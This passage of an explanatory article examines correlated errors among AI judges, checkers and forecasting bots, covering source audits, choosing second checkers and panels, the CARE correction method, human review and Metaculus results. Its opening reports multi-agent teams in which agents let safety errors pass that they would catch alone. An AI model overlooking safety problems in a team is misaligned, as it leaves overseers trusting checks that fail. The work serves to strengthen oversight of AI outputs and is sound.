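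That adjustment doesn't prove cause and effect. The model that searched the agents' records for these behaviours also knew how each program had performed, which could have biased its judgement. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

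The two problems need different remedies. If every agent would miss an error even when working alone, the team needs a checker with different weaknesses or better evidence. If an agent would catch the error alone but lets it pass in a team, someone has to be responsible for catching it. In the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and had permission to change any part of it.

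## How to find and add independent sources

A team whose members share a blind spot needs a checker that doesn't share it. Testing all the candidate sources together on the kind of work they will do is a better way to find one than going by company name. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, false agreement hardly fell.

### Auditing a set of sources

The audit begins with a list of everything that could influence several sources at once. For people, this includes what they have read, where they trained and whom they consulted. For language models, it includes the base model, the training data, any distillation, the reward signal, the prompt and the search service. How complete the list is for models depends on what companies disclose. Kim and colleagues found two companies' models that made almost identical errors but had no publicly stated connection.

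Every source should then answer the same questions. The auditor must know the right answers, and the sources must not have seen them. Models that have memorised the answers will seem to share no mistakes, but will make the same mistakes on new questions. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked three models from 2025 about events dating back to 2019, some of which their training text may have described. He flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked, because all three models were right and more than 95% confident. This rule also flags easy questions and misses leaks that only one model had memorised. Leaving out the flagged questions greatly lowered the models' measured accuracy but hardly changed the average correlation between their errors.

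The auditor can now compare the sources' joint errors with the number expected by chance. To allow for difficulty, the auditor should group the questions by how hard they are and multiply the error rates within each level. In the earlier example of a test with easy and hard halves, this raises the expected share of joint errors from 7.6% to 12.6%. If two judges were both wrong on 15% of the questions, difficulty would explain about 5 points of the 7.4-point excess, leaving 2.4 points unexplained.

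The difficulty ratings should come from outside the audited group. Even people's ratings are an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so the auditor should keep the results both with and without the adjustment for difficulty. The auditor can use the adjusted results to help find pairs of sources with a hidden link, and the unadjusted results to judge how far to trust an answer on which the sources agree.

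The next step is to calculate the effective number of judges and the joint failure rate, with an interval for each. A common method is to draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate both figures. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results for each figure is its interval. Each draw must keep all the sources' answers to a question together, since separating them would lose the link between their errors that the audit measures. This method can't give a useful interval for the joint failure rate if the sources never all failed together, because every new set will also show a rate of zero. With no joint failures on 200 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

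Neither figure measures how far the whole group errs in one direction, so the auditor should also report each source's average error. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of an event by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the measurements for each kind of work. In *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, Kotte (2026) trained models to label the words in English text, for example as the name of a person or a place, and tested them on 51 other language settings. In most of these, XLM-R was more accurate than Gemma and was also the more useful second opinion. Both results were reversed in Japanese and Chinese, which an average over all the languages would have hidden.

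However, splitting 1,000 questions equally among ten subjects leaves 100 for each, which makes the intervals about three times as wide.

### Choosing between two checkers

Suppose a developer has a checker that misses 10% of false claims and can add one of two others. The more accurate candidate misses only 5%, but its misses correlate at 0.3 with the existing checker's. The less accurate one misses 15%, but its misses are uncorrelated with the existing checker's. By the false-agreement formula, adding the more accurate candidate leaves 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.065 of false claims undetected, or about 2.5%. Adding the less accurate one leaves 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.5%, so that pair catches more false claims. The more accurate candidate would be the better choice if its correlation were below about 0.15.

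This comparison leaves out false alarms, which are objections to true claims. The table assumes that 100 out of 1,000 claims are false and that a person reviews any claim that either checker objects to. The existing checker and both candidates each object to 5% of true claims, and their false alarms are as correlated as their misses. The last row shows a checker that objects to 85% of claims at random.

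| Added to the existing checker | False claims undetected (of 100) | True claims sent for review (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 45 |
| Misses 5%, correlation 0.3 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Misses 15%, correlation 0 | 1.5 | 88 |
| Objects at random to 85% of claims | 1.5 | 772 |

Choosing the uncorrelated candidate over the more accurate one catches about one more false claim per thousand and sends about 13 more true claims for review. It is therefore worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary review. The random objector also misses 15% of false claims, and its misses are uncorrelated, so a developer who looked only at missed errors would rate it as highly as a real checker.

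If the existing checker stays the same, the number of undetected errors depends only on how many of its misses the new checker catches. The more accurate candidate catches about 75% of them, and the less accurate one catches 85%. Kotte tested this rule for choosing a second model. The second model could not change the first model's labels, but its probabilities helped determine which outputs were risky enough to send to a person.

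Kotte compared 576 pairings of taggers on three English datasets. Choosing the model that was most often right where the first was wrong achieved 82% of the improvement possible with the best partner. Choosing by overall score achieved 69%, no better than choosing at random. Choosing the model with the lowest error correlation achieved 75%, but the gap between 75% and 82% could be due to chance. Kotte then committed to the first of these rules before selecting a fourth dataset, where it achieved 89%, compared with 76% for a random choice.

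Pairing two models may help one much more than the other. On one dataset, Gemma improved XLM-R's ranking of risky outputs by 32%, while XLM-R improved Gemma's by only 8%. A correlation can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

The rule needs about 100 labelled errors by the first model. If that model misses 10% of false claims, finding 100 misses takes about 1,000 false claims with known answers. When one candidate was a general language model that supplied only labels while the others supplied probabilities, the rule achieved 62% of the possible improvement, slightly less than a random choice. The evidence comes from tagging text, so a developer who wants to check longer answers would have to test the rule again.

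### Choosing a whole panel

When errors are independent, the most accurate models always make the best panel, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may add more. They measure what a model adds in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. If errors are equally common whichever answer is true,

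information added = information in the model's answer − overlap with the panel's answers + overlap with the panel's errors

The last term corrects for the middle term, which subtracts too much, although it seems to reward a model for sharing the panel's mistakes. Suppose the panel has one model that is right 90% of the time, and the candidate is equally accurate, with a phi of 0.5 between their errors. The candidate's answer carries 0.53 bits on its own. The two models' answers overlap by 0.56 bits and their errors by 0.11, so the candidate adds about 0.08 bits. Without the last term, the candidate would score −0.03 and a coin toss, which overlaps with nothing, would score 0, so a developer who penalised all overlap would choose the coin.

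Turkmen and colleagues saw a milder form of this mistake in experiments with medical questions, which they converted from multiple-choice to yes-or-no. They chose panels from 12 models, adding one model at a time. A rule that penalised all overlap added models that were right only 66% to 71% of the time, although the best model's accuracy was 83%. Choosing by accuracy alone selected four OpenAI models in a row. The full formula selected two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. A panel of five chosen this way was wrong on 16.3% of the questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

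That is a small gain for running five models. In one of the runs, the best model alone was wrong on 16.9% of questions. Results were similar on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. A panel of six models was wrong on 14.1% of questions, and the best single model was wrong on 15.0% in one run.

Adding more models eventually made the panel worse. Turkmen and colleagues combined answers by looking up how often each pattern of yes and no answers had occurred with each true answer. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, so most were too rare to learn from, and the full panel of 13 was wrong on about 17.1% of the MMLU questions. A majority vote avoids this problem but makes less use of the differences between models.

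### Correcting for what judges have in common

Another approach keeps the same judges and tries to remove the effect of whatever they share. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single judge model with a panel of smaller ones, but early panels like theirs simply pooled the verdicts, which leaves shared errors in place. Kohli tested reweighting methods, which did little to remove those errors.

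*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the shared influences directly. It assumes that a judge's score depends on the answer's quality, on other features that affect many judges, such as length, and on links between particular judges. The method needs no answer key. It first separates the influences that affect many judges from the links between a few, then takes the strongest common influence to be quality and gives more weight to the judges whose scores follow it most closely.

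Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. On each of six datasets where the judges gave scores, the method's average error was lower than that of a majority vote or a plain average. The largest reduction they highlight, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where the reduction relative to a plain average was 9%. Across all six datasets, the reduction averaged 17% relative to a plain average and 13% relative to a majority vote.

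The results were less consistent on six datasets where the judges classified texts or chose between two answers. One version of the method beat both majority voting and averaging on all six. The other was less accurate than averaging on three, and on one of these it was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for averaging. A developer with no correct answers to check against couldn't tell which version to trust on a new task.

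The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length affects every judge's scores more than correctness does, the method will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that most favor long answers. When this seems likely, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which shared influence is quality. The effect of a factual error common to all the judges is harder to remove, because it raises all their scores for a wrong answer just as real quality would.

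### Human reviewers and outside checks

People are an obvious source of different judgement. In Kohli's comparison, which was generous to people, ten people counted as about twice as many independent judges as the nine models did. But a reviewer who reads a model's verdict first may adopt its mistakes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from a chatbot made people's decisions more similar. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgement before they see the model's.

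If developers send human reviewers only the claims on which models disagree, nobody will look at the errors that the models share. Developers can estimate how common these errors are by also sending reviewers a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. If a reviewer checks 100 of these claims and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the agreed claims are false, provided that the reviewer would have noticed an error. A reviewer who learned the subject from the same sources as the models may miss the errors they share.

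Other checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Running a program shows what it does with a given input. A measurement can settle how hot a liquid is. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of an argument written in a formal language, shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. These checks can still fail, but usually not because of a falsehood that several models learned from the same text.

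Suppose two models checking claims miss 2.5% of the false ones, and an outside test catches 60% of those. Then 1% of false claims remain undetected. The test might catch fewer if the errors the models miss are also ones its author didn't think of. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had passed 200 tests, and many still failed together on unusual inputs.

Formal proof leaves a different gap, because the formal statement may not require everything its author wanted. For example, someone who wants a program that sorts a list may require only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The requirement must also state that the output contains the same items as the input. If a model wrote the requirement, a second model reviewing it may miss the same omission.

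An outside check can also inherit a model's errors if a model designs it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 programs that scored answers on qualities such as readability and factuality. Adding eight of the programs to the panel of judge models and correcting for shared influences made the combined scores 15% more accurate than a majority vote. The programs have no random error, since they always give the same score to the same answer, but they are closer to additional judges than to measurements because each applies GPT-4o's idea of a good answer.

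### When accuracy makes up for dependence

A dependent group can outperform an independent one if its members are accurate enough. Nine copies of a source that is right 92% of the time do slightly better than the majority of the nine independent voters in the earlier example, who were each right 70% of the time. But when all nine independent voters agree, they are almost certain to be right, while nine agreeing copies are still right only 92% of the time, because their agreement adds no evidence beyond one copy's answer, however accurate the source is.

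Forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus show how accurate a team of AI systems can be. The entrants are bots, programs that typically search for news and ask one or more language models for a probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The score for each question was

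100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are those the teams gave to the outcome that actually occurred. The bots' average score was −0.26, which means that they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, but the bots had improved greatly from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to probabilities about 18% lower.

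Neither Wilson's published findings nor Metaculus's report on the spring round gives a correlation between the bots' errors, but there are reasons to expect a substantial one. In a survey after the spring round, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all said their bots used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Some bots also got their news from the same search service. The maker of one bot in the spring team had added Grok, a model from another company, because its errors were less correlated with the other models' errors.

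Correlated errors could also explain why the improvement from adding bots to a team stopped in spring, but so could the weakness of the added bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Ten equally good, independent bots should have done clearly better than two, but each bot that joined had ranked lower than those already in the team. The differences between small teams were also within the range of chance.

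The high error correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is inconclusive, partly because of the problem of shared outcomes. It also comes from older models that all received the same prompt and were much less accurate than Metaculus's human community on the same questions.

The professionals were not fully independent either. In spring they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, while the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The comparison was between two teams of accurate forecasters, each with an unknown amount of dependence among its members, so it does not show how much either team would gain from greater independence.

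Adding more bots did not help. In the summer round, a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Combining disease forecasts has shown a similar limit. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined from many research groups. The combined forecast's error was 34% below a standard baseline's, and the best single model's was 33% below. The paper attributes the small difference to correlated errors.
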